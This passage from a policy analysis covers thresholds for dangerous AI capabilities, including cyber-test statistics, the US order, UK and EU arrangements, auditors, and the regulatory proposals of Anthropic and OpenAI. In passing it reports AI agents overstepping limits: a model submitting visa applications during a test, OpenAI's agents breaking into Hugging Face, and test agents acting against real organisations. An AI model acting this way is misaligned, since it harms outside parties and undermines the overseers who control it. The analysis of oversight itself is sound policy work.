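This trigger gives a late warning. Officials need at least three months of data, and the gains they measure predate the newest model's contributions to research. A company could also postpone a release to lower its apparent rate, although outside auditors with access to unreleased models could detect this. The score doesn't show whether the acceleration came from AI or from the company buying more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may justify precautions whatever its cause, because it leaves defenders less time to adapt.

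The proposal is also very permissive. A company that progressed at 4.9 times the trend for a whole year would make almost five years' progress without crossing the threshold. A government could prevent this by adding a limit for longer periods, such as double the trend over twelve months. It would still need to test what individual models can do, because the speed of progress doesn't show which abilities are improving.

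### How many trials?

Anterola and colleagues want their cyber threshold to apply to every company, and two releases in April 2026 show why. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its "High" level for cyber capability and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network, but it crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy didn't have one. Both models would have crossed the proposed threshold.

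Because one completed run is enough to lift the lower end of the confidence range above zero, the number of runs decides how sensitive the test is. If a model's true success rate is p and testers make n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| True success rate | Chance of detection in 10 runs | In 30 runs | In 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
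| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten trials in a row (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Evaluators would need 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A 5% success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. At UK AISI's price of about $85 a run, an attacker would spend an average of $1,700 on computing per success, although repeated attempts on a real network might alert its defenders. Fifty-nine test runs would cost about $5,000.

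More runs also make weaker models more likely to cross the threshold. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of crossing it in 59 runs. By picking a number of runs, a government therefore also chooses which models to regulate, even if unintentionally. It would do better to first decide what success rate worries it and how sure it wants to be of detecting a model with that rate, then calculate the number of runs.

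Officials could reduce false alarms by requiring the lower end of the range to exceed 5% instead of zero. A model would then need at least three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5 had two when UK AISI first reported its result, so it would not have met the threshold. The test would also miss a model with a true success rate of 20% about two times in three. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because any other figure is harder to defend if a developer disputes it.

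Enough runs can also help a developer show that a model rarely succeeds. If the model fails all 59 runs, officials can be 95% confident that its true success rate under those conditions is below 5%. If it fails all of only ten runs, a rate of up to 31% remains plausible.

Finishing this network is the lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. Higher ones would cover finding unknown software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets. The researchers keep these thresholds separate because progress is uneven. When they wrote, AI agents had already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but this did not show that agents could take over a hardened network.

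### Safety margins and early reports

More trials reduce the effect of chance on the results, but they cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing or brings out too little of what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safety margin for such errors and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It argues for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and for erring on the side of safety where data are scarce. A margin is easiest to justify when officials say which uncertainty it covers, because they can then reduce it as the evidence improves.

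Thresholds should also leave time to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse advises setting a reporting level well below the level for action, and results from the simulated network suggest how a government could do this. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 of the network's 32 steps on average. Opus 4.6 reached 16 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview first finished the network in April.

If developers had been required to report any model that averaged ten steps, officials could have had more than four months' notice of the first complete attack. A threshold of 16 steps would have given them two months. These levels are easy to pick in hindsight, and the next jump could be larger. Still, measuring partial progress can give a warning that counting completed runs cannot, since no model before April completed a run.

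The reporting level can be low because a false alarm there does little harm. A developer sends in its results, and officials may run more tests. A false alarm at the action level does much more harm, since it can delay a product or take it away from people who use it for legitimate work. The action level therefore needs stronger evidence, but collecting it should not take so long that the capability has already spread.

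### Keeping thresholds up to date

Even a well-chosen threshold needs regular revision. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, but the Act sets no formula for doing so. Scholefield and colleagues describe one treaty proposal that includes a review at least once a year. They also cite other researchers who recommend revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

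Under Barnett's range, the compute needed for a dangerous capability could fall by a factor of 3 to 60 between yearly reviews, but by a factor of two at most between reviews held every two months. Frequent changes make it harder for developers to plan, but a government that reviews its threshold once a year would need to set it much lower to get the same protection.

Reviewers also need evidence about models that fall below the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. For example, officials could test a sample of models just below the threshold each year and lower it if any showed a dangerous capability. They could raise it if most models just above it proved harmless. If the threshold were based on capability instead of compute, they would need a harder test ready before the best models succeed on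 every run of the current one.

Revision can also weaken a rule. Anthropic's earlier policy named cyber attack as a possible danger but postponed setting a threshold for it, and the February 2026 version dropped the category without deciding on one. Developers could press a government to weaken a threshold whenever it is about to affect a product. One protection would be to lower the compute threshold automatically each year unless officials publish evidence for keeping it unchanged. The rule would sometimes cover harmless models, but a missed review would no longer leave it outdated.

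## Deciding who sets the threshold and who checks it

Under a rule requiring three completed runs of the simulated network, GPT-5.5 would have been below the threshold on UK AISI's first count and over it on the revised one. Somebody has to decide which count applies, and the decision could hold up a major product. A government has five jobs to hand out:

- Writing the standard: choosing the test and the score that counts as dangerous.
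- Running the test: getting access to the model and making a serious effort at elicitation.
- Declaring the threshold crossed: deciding that a particular model has met the standard, so that its developer's duties begin.
- Reviewing the decision: hearing a developer's objections and looking for mistakes in either direction.
- Informing the public: publishing what people outside the process need to know.

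One agency could do all five quickly. But officials who wrote a poor test are badly placed to notice its flaws, and they can adjust the standard to get the decision they want. These problems matter less when the evidence is public. The US road safety agency sets standards, crash-tests cars and publishes its data, so carmakers and consumer groups can check its work. An agency that works in secret needs someone else to check its work.

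### Where each job could go

A standards agency is the least controversial place for technical work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that prefers this voluntary arrangement to anything coercive. But a standards agency usually cannot make a company cooperate, and the Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business.

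An intelligence agency knows more about real attackers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, has cleared staff and secure computers. It also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 some of the agency's staff lost access to a model they had been using. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August its deputy director wanted access to every model. The agency's interest in using these models creates a conflict of interest, because it might prefer to keep a model's abilities secret or be lenient with a developer that gives it generous access. There is no public evidence that either has happened. The NSA's expertise is in cyber security, so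 it would be an odd choice to judge biological risk.

An independent regulator has leaders whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, powers set out in law, and usually a duty to give reasons that a company can challenge. Creating one requires legislation, which could take years, and the regulator would have to hire from the few companies it regulates. Outside assessors can add expertise sooner and have more distance from politicians, but they need funding and cannot impose duties on anyone.

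None of these bodies suits all five jobs. For example, an intelligence agency may be the best choice to write a secret hacking test but the worst to tell the public about it.

### How Executive Order 14409 came about

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, citing the risk that people would use its coding abilities to attack critical infrastructure. Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk* connects this decision to pressure for a formal government review. The US government first expanded its existing arrangements. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted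 from US government website* reports that the details then disappeared from the department's website and that officials did not immediately explain why.

President Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, though some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to the vice president, considered the two texts otherwise practically the same and judged that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument.

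The text published in the Federal Register covers only cyber capability. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. A model over the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber security agency, among others.

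The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. Because the sentence follows a clause about where to set the threshold, it could mean only that the director chooses the level, in which case the order would not specify who judges each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the view that the director both sets the threshold and judges each model, which seems to be the common understanding.

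A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. It can then give the government access for any period up to 30 days before giving the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer helps officials choose these partners. The order rules out using this process as authority to require licensing or approval before release. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a mandatory system without relying on an act of Congress.

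The order contains no appeal procedure for developers and does not require anyone to tell the public which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work. The review could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

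### The American, British and European arrangements

| Job | United States, Order 14409 | UK AISI | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Three departments, with the NSA director deciding | Writes its own tests, but sets no legal threshold | Legislators set the compute threshold, and the Commission can change it |
| Running the test | Unclear from the order | UK AISI, with the developer's agreement | Developers, with the AI Office able to run its own |
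| Declaring the threshold crossed | NSA director | No such power | Commission |
| Reviewing the decision | Nobody named | No designation to review | Commission on request, and the EU courts |
| Informing the public | Nobody named | UK AISI publishes many results | Commission publishes a list of designated models |

The UK created its institute as a testing body inside the science ministry and gave it no regulatory powers. The institute depends on companies' goodwill for early access, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. Even so, it has published results that reflect badly on well-known models, revised its own estimates in public and disclosed that agents in one of its tests acted against real organisations. Much of what the public knows about the hacking abilities of American models comes from the institute.

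The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European industry, so the Office does not answer to a separate regulator. Still, the AI Act has several checks that the American order lacks. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The threshold is a published number, so a developer can work out in advance whether its model will cross it.

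Six months is a long time when a company's models are out of date within a year, so the reassessment may come too late to be much use. The EU process also relies mainly on compute, which officials can count without secret tests. The Commission would find it harder to be as open about a threshold based on what intelligence agencies know about cyber attacks.

### A finished framework that stayed private

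The White House met its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) notes that officials would not immediately say which measures the tests used or how they would report the results.

On 4 August the administration went through the framework with companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms among those present. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites Semafor's reporting that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. Both accounts can be true if officials included only a few of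 the smaller firms.

The order classifies only the tests and the threshold, not the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and the choice of trusted partners. A White House official told Axios that this did not oblige the administration to publicize the framework. It was also unclear to US allies whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

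Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. By the 3rd, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On the 9th, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, wrote to the president asking for its release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed a day later that it was still unpublished, and Conner found the same in mid-October.

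### The condition of CAISSI

The body with the most experience testing models for the US government is in poor shape. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

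*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News dated 8 November, reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At an assumed $300,000 per specialist, that would pay for 33 people and no equipment. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

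CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the halt to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, citing national security. The halt, which the Associated Press also reported, is more certain than Cairncross's role in it.

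Control has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November, former officials were telling the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

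If these accounts are right, Cairncross advises the NSA director on the threshold, helps manage the centre that tests models, and decides what the centre may publish. One official is therefore involved in at least three of the five jobs, and nobody outside the administration can check whether he does them well.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. Developers could train a model on published tasks and get a misleading score. A task based on an unknown flaw in real software would show attackers how to exploit it. Officials may also be using knowledge of foreign hackers that they gained by spying on them. These reasons apply with very different force to different parts of the process:

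| Information | Main reason for secrecy | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train on them, and attackers could copy them | Few experts can find mistakes |
| Threshold score | A developer could hold a model just below it | Companies cannot plan, and officials can move it unnoticed |
| Designated models | The list shows thieves what to steal | Hospitals and utilities get no warning |
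| Deadlines, responsibilities and appeals | Hardly any | Nobody can tell whether officials followed the rules |

In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the 28 organisations accept that officials may have to withhold some portions, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The last row of the table seems easy to disclose, because knowing how long an appeal takes would not help an attacker. The threshold is harder, but officials could publish a plain description of the ability that worries them, such as taking over a weakly defended company network, while keeping the tasks and exact score secret. A developer would then know roughly where it stood.

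The letter also argues that if only the largest companies know the rules, they can design their models and safeguards around them, while a small laboratory may find out late that its model qualifies. Three of the biggest developers commented on the draft, so this concern is more than theoretical. Consulting the companies that a voluntary scheme depends on is normal, but consulting only some of them can give those companies a commercial advantage.

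Secrecy also causes trouble inside the companies. One commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at AI laboratories have no security clearance, so the engineers who would have to change a model may never learn which result caused the problem. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to rules that are both secret and voluntary. Public pressure is a main reason to keep a voluntary promise, but the public cannot press a company to follow rules it has never seen.

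Jake Taylor, who established the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, goes further than the letter. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Public tests quickly become less useful, so a better arrangement would pair a public benchmark that anyone can rerun with a secret one that officials use to check whether a model has merely learned the public tasks.

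Classifying information isn't enough to keep it safe. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could attract attackers. The government has to spend more on security as it collects more of this information.

### Political control

Critics tend to underrate the case for bringing testers close to the president. If testers find that a model can break into company networks, several departments may need to respond together within hours. According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISSI's leaders should be closer to decision-makers. Supporters quoted by ABC News think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Voters can also hold a president responsible for a bad decision more easily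 than an unknown official at a standards institute.

Critics worry that political control could lead the administration to soften findings to please an industry it wants to promote, or to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company it dislikes. The James Madison Institute also fears that officials might use their power over a model to object to political opinions in its output.

Within two weeks of the order, the administration barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the decision chaotic. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration over safeguards on military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the ban had more to do with that dispute than with the model, and called the system arbitrary.

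The evidence for retaliation is thin. By late June the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a comparable quarrel between OpenAI and the administration, so a general fear of powerful cyber models is a simpler explanation for both decisions. But the classified tests were not due until August, so officials restricted both models before the order required a threshold to exist. With a published standard, outsiders could have compared the two models' scores and checked whether the government treated them alike.

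A president could reduce this suspicion without giving up the final decision. The testers could put their finding in writing before any political official sees it. If the White House then overruled them, it would have to record its reasons and send them to the congressional committees that already handle classified information. This would add perhaps a day to an urgent decision. A determined president could still ignore the testers, but doing so would leave evidence.

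### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit organisations that work for government under long-term contracts. Several already do AI and cyber security work for the agencies named in the order.

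Federal officials would still make the final decision. The arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after outside assessors examine them. The research centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, so officials could show them the classified tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money and have no stake in whether a particular model qualifies.

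This would make the assessors independent of the companies but not of the government. The Defense Department pays for the centres, and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test is bad. Congress could reduce the problem by choosing the assessors itself or by receiving their reports directly.

A second opinion is also less useful if it relies on the same tests as the first. Suppose the NSA misjudges 10 models in every 100, and an assessor catches 70% of ordinary mistakes. If all 10 mistakes are ordinary, three remain. But if five come from a flaw in the tests, and the assessor reruns those tests without questioning them, the assessor misses all five and, on average, 1.5 of the others. That leaves 6.5 mistakes, more than twice as many. Assessors should therefore examine the NSA's tests and also run some of their own.

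The federation acknowledges that another layer takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have staff and contracts. Delay is probably a bigger problem than money. If assessors took ten days per model, they would use a third of the longest review the order allows. They could avoid most of the delay by checking the tests once in advance, then examining only disputed or borderline models. In an emergency, the NSA director could act at once and let the assessors confirm or reverse the decision within a fixed period.

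The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the civilian cyber security agency. Early access lets a bank or power company find and fix its weaknesses before attackers have the same model, so a firm that officials exclude has a fair claim to know why. Criteria based on what an organisation does would make it harder for officials to reward political friends. Publishing the criteria would not require anyone to disclose which models are covered.

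*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors look beyond cyber capability and examine a company's whole safety and security operation, including models that only its own staff use. It sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies and would gain from the proposal, although their frankness about the upper levels counts in the proposal's favour.

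The usual danger is that a company shops around for a lenient auditor. The paper recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants who audit US public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

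Such auditors could check whether a company ran its tests properly and gave the government the right version of a model. They are less suited to declaring that a model has crossed a national security threshold, since most could not see the classified evidence, and a private firm should not decide when public duties begin. The White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 did not settle how companies' promises would be monitored, and accredited auditors could take on that work sooner than a new regulator.

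## Attaching actions and legal force to a threshold

Once officials declare that a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to act. The response can be as light as a report to a regulator or as heavy as an order to stop training. A government can require a response only if it has the legal power to do so.

### Seven possible actions

The table lists the main options from mildest to most severe. The speeds are rough estimates, because governments have hardly used the heavier powers.

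| Action | Legal power a government needs | Speed once the power exists |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A duty to report, with a penalty for silence | Hours to days |
| Outside audit | A right for the auditor to see models, staff and records | Weeks to months |
| Stronger security | Power to set a security standard and inspect against it | Days to limit staff access, years to resist a hostile state |
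| Staged access | Power to attach conditions to a release | Days, if the company already vets its users |
| Delayed release | Power to forbid a release for a time | Immediate, but only before the release |
| Recall | Power to order a model off the market | Hours for a model on the company's own servers, never complete for downloaded weights |
| Halt to training | Power over work inside the company, and a way to check on it | Minutes to stop a run, much longer to confirm that nobody has restarted it |

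Some mild actions take longer than drastic ones. An audit takes weeks, for example, while a recall can take effect the same day. A government that starts late may therefore have to use a harsher measure than the danger justifies. Appointing auditors and improving security before any model nears the threshold would keep the milder options open.

Companies can take most of these steps without an order. Anthropic voluntarily limited Claude Mythos at first to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reports that it added another 150 organisations in June. Staged access works well for widening the group as defenders catch up, but a company cannot withdraw access once people have downloaded the weights.

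### Automatic triggers and official discretion

A rule can trigger an action automatically when a model gets a certain test result, or it can leave the decision to an official. An automatic rule delays a harmless model whenever the test wrongly flags it as dangerous. An official can spot a false alarm and act on a danger the test was not designed to find. But the official may hesitate when a powerful company or adviser objects, as President Trump reportedly did over his own AI order in May.

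Suppose developers finish 20 advanced models a year, two of them dangerous. A test flags both dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of the 18 harmless ones, or 1.8 a year on average. If a rule automatically delayed every flagged model, almost half of the delays would be needless.

Now suppose officials review each flagged model. They clear two-thirds of the false alarms, which avoids 1.2 needless delays a year. Under pressure, they also clear 30% of the dangerous models, which lets through 0.6 a year. Discretion is then better only if releasing a dangerous model does less than twice as much harm as needlessly delaying a harmless one (1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2). That is unlikely if the delay lasts two weeks. Discretion makes more sense for recalls, because a mistaken recall does far more harm than a mistaken delay when hospitals and businesses may already depend on the model.

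This suggests that crossing a threshold should automatically trigger notification, further testing and short delays, while officials decide on recalls and halts to training. A short delay could start automatically, end early if an official gives written reasons, and continue past a fixed date only if a court agrees. If officials hesitated, the delay would hold the model back at first, when they know least about it, but not indefinitely.

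### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

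- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord sets no capability threshold and does not define what counts as fixing a problem. A company could discover a dangerous capability, improve a filter and release the model on schedule without breaking its promise.

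According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board review by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

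The accord also does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap is real, since a firm that helped design a company's controls could also audit them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that companies can still decide how much oversight they get.

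Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

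The administration has since sounded stricter. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the president's AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, and one of its vice chairs is to build a reporting system.

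Companies still have reason to take such warnings seriously, because a government with no clear power to delay a model can still create problems for its developer. The administration restricted Claude Fable 5 in June and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. It did both without a published standard, so developers cannot predict when it will intervene.

### California's law and the EU's powers

California's SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. If a large developer publishes a framework and then breaks it, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Companies set their own thresholds and can update them as the technology changes, so legislators did not have to choose one.

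The drawback is that a careful company takes on more legal risk than a vague one. A framework that commits the company to withhold a model at a stated test score is easy to break, while one under which it "may consider" a delay is almost impossible to break. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The European Union does not have to rely on a company's own wording. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the powers that the European Commission has held over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026:

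| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Require corrective measures |
| 101 | Fine the developer |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate a model before its release. On 11 September, after reports of OpenAI's agents misbehaving, a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to particular incidents.

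The Commission began more gently, with formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received them. Starting with questions is reasonable for a new regulator, though it also reflects the regulator's size. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or roughly one for each company on Mills's count.

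Strong powers also help little if a regulator learns of a problem late. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. Neither the accord nor the EU's list of powers expressly covers halting a training run. The Commission might try to order a halt as a corrective measure, but this would be legally untested because the powers its spokesman described concern a model's availability on the market.

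### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), both proposed binding federal rules. Both companies want published safety frameworks, outside evaluation, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for companies that break the rules. Neither asks for blanket immunity from lawsuits. They differ most on what the government should be allowed to do about a dangerous model.

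| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Developers of the most capable models, at thresholds to be set later |
| Government test before release | Not required at first | Required, once CAISI has the staff and equipment |
| Power to block a model | Several options, tied to listed violations | None |
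| If an evaluation is late | The missing evaluation is a violation | The company may release without penalty |
| Outside review | An evaluator publishes its opinion of the company's risk report | Yearly compliance audits, plus periodic technical assessments that go to CAISI |
| State laws | Remain unless federal law is at least as strict as the proposal | Give way to federal law on frontier safety |

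Anthropic proposes letting an agency act against an AI company in four situations: the company has not completed its required reports or evaluations, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the company or evaluator found that the company's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from deploying more models until it corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

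Anthropic presents these powers as options and outright recommends only the penalties for false statements and missing reports. It also lists ways to limit the agency. One would require officials to go to court for each remedy, with temporary measures allowed when a catastrophe is imminent. Another would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. That would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but it would prevent officials from acting if classified tests showed a danger that both the company and its evaluator had missed.

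OpenAI's proposal would give the government better information and less power. CAISI would test the model and recommend safeguards, but the company would make the final decision and publish the findings along with its response. A company that ignored a serious warning would have to do so in public, which would deter some reckless releases.

The deadline is the weak point of this plan. If CAISI (now called CAISSI) ran out of time because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model untested. Companies need some protection from endless reviews, and OpenAI says the duty should wait until the centre is ready. But the centre is already short of money and stable leadership. Congress could pass OpenAI's rule but leave the centre underfunded, so that the mandatory test seldom happens. Anthropic's version makes a missing evaluation the company's problem, which gives the company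 a reason to start early.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches also differ in how they treat state laws. Under OpenAI's approach, a weak federal law could replace stronger state rules on the same risks. Under Anthropic's, states would lose authority only over the specific tasks that a strict federal law took on, so companies working in several states would face more duplication.

Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board and set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost a company $91 million, while under SB 53 a company might accept a $1 million fine as the price of a release. Even $91 million is less than 0.2% of a company's revenue if it brings in $50 billion a year, so Anthropic's proposal to scale penalties to global revenue would work better against the largest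 developers.

### Two weeks before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model to the public in 14 days. In the company's own test, the model took over a simulated corporate network without human help. The safeguards are unfinished, but the company wants to keep the release date.

| Regime | Who outside the company must hear before release | Who can stop the release | On what authority |
|---|---|---|---|
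| White House accord | Nobody | The company's managers and board | Their ordinary control of the company |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, unless the company volunteers for review | The company | The order gives officials no power to block |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | The company | The state can only seek a fine if the release breaks the framework |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office by release day, if the company signed the Code of Practice | The European Commission, within the EU | Article 93, with fines for refusal |
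| Anthropic's proposal | Nobody by a fixed date, though an outside evaluator may find out | An agency or court, if a listed violation exists | A new federal law |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI, which tests the model itself | The company | CAISI could only recommend safeguards |

Under the accord, the internal team would report the result to the board committee, assuming both exist. The auditor might not look at the model for months. The task force wants to hear about rogue behaviour, which would not include a model attacking a simulated network because testers asked it to. The company could also ask for a federal review under the June order, but only 14 of the possible 30 days remain unless it postpones the launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms that officials could not use the review to block the launch.

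In California, whether a company may release a model before its safeguards are finished depends on what the company has promised. If its framework requires finished safeguards before release, releasing the model without them would break the law. If the framework has no threshold for cyber attacks, as was the case with Anthropic's when it tested Mythos Preview, the release would not break the law. A company whose threshold would block a release might also change the threshold the day before and publish its reasons up to 29 days after the release. A court might reject such a late change, but the model would already be public.

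The EU has the power to stop the release but may not have enough time to use it. If an employee tipped off the AI Office on the first day, the Office could demand the test results, examine the model and ask the Commission to restrict it. A unit of 36 people would find it hard to do all that in two weeks. If the Office first learned of the result from the company's report on release day, the Commission could only restrict the model after people had started using it. The company could also still release the model on schedule outside the EU.

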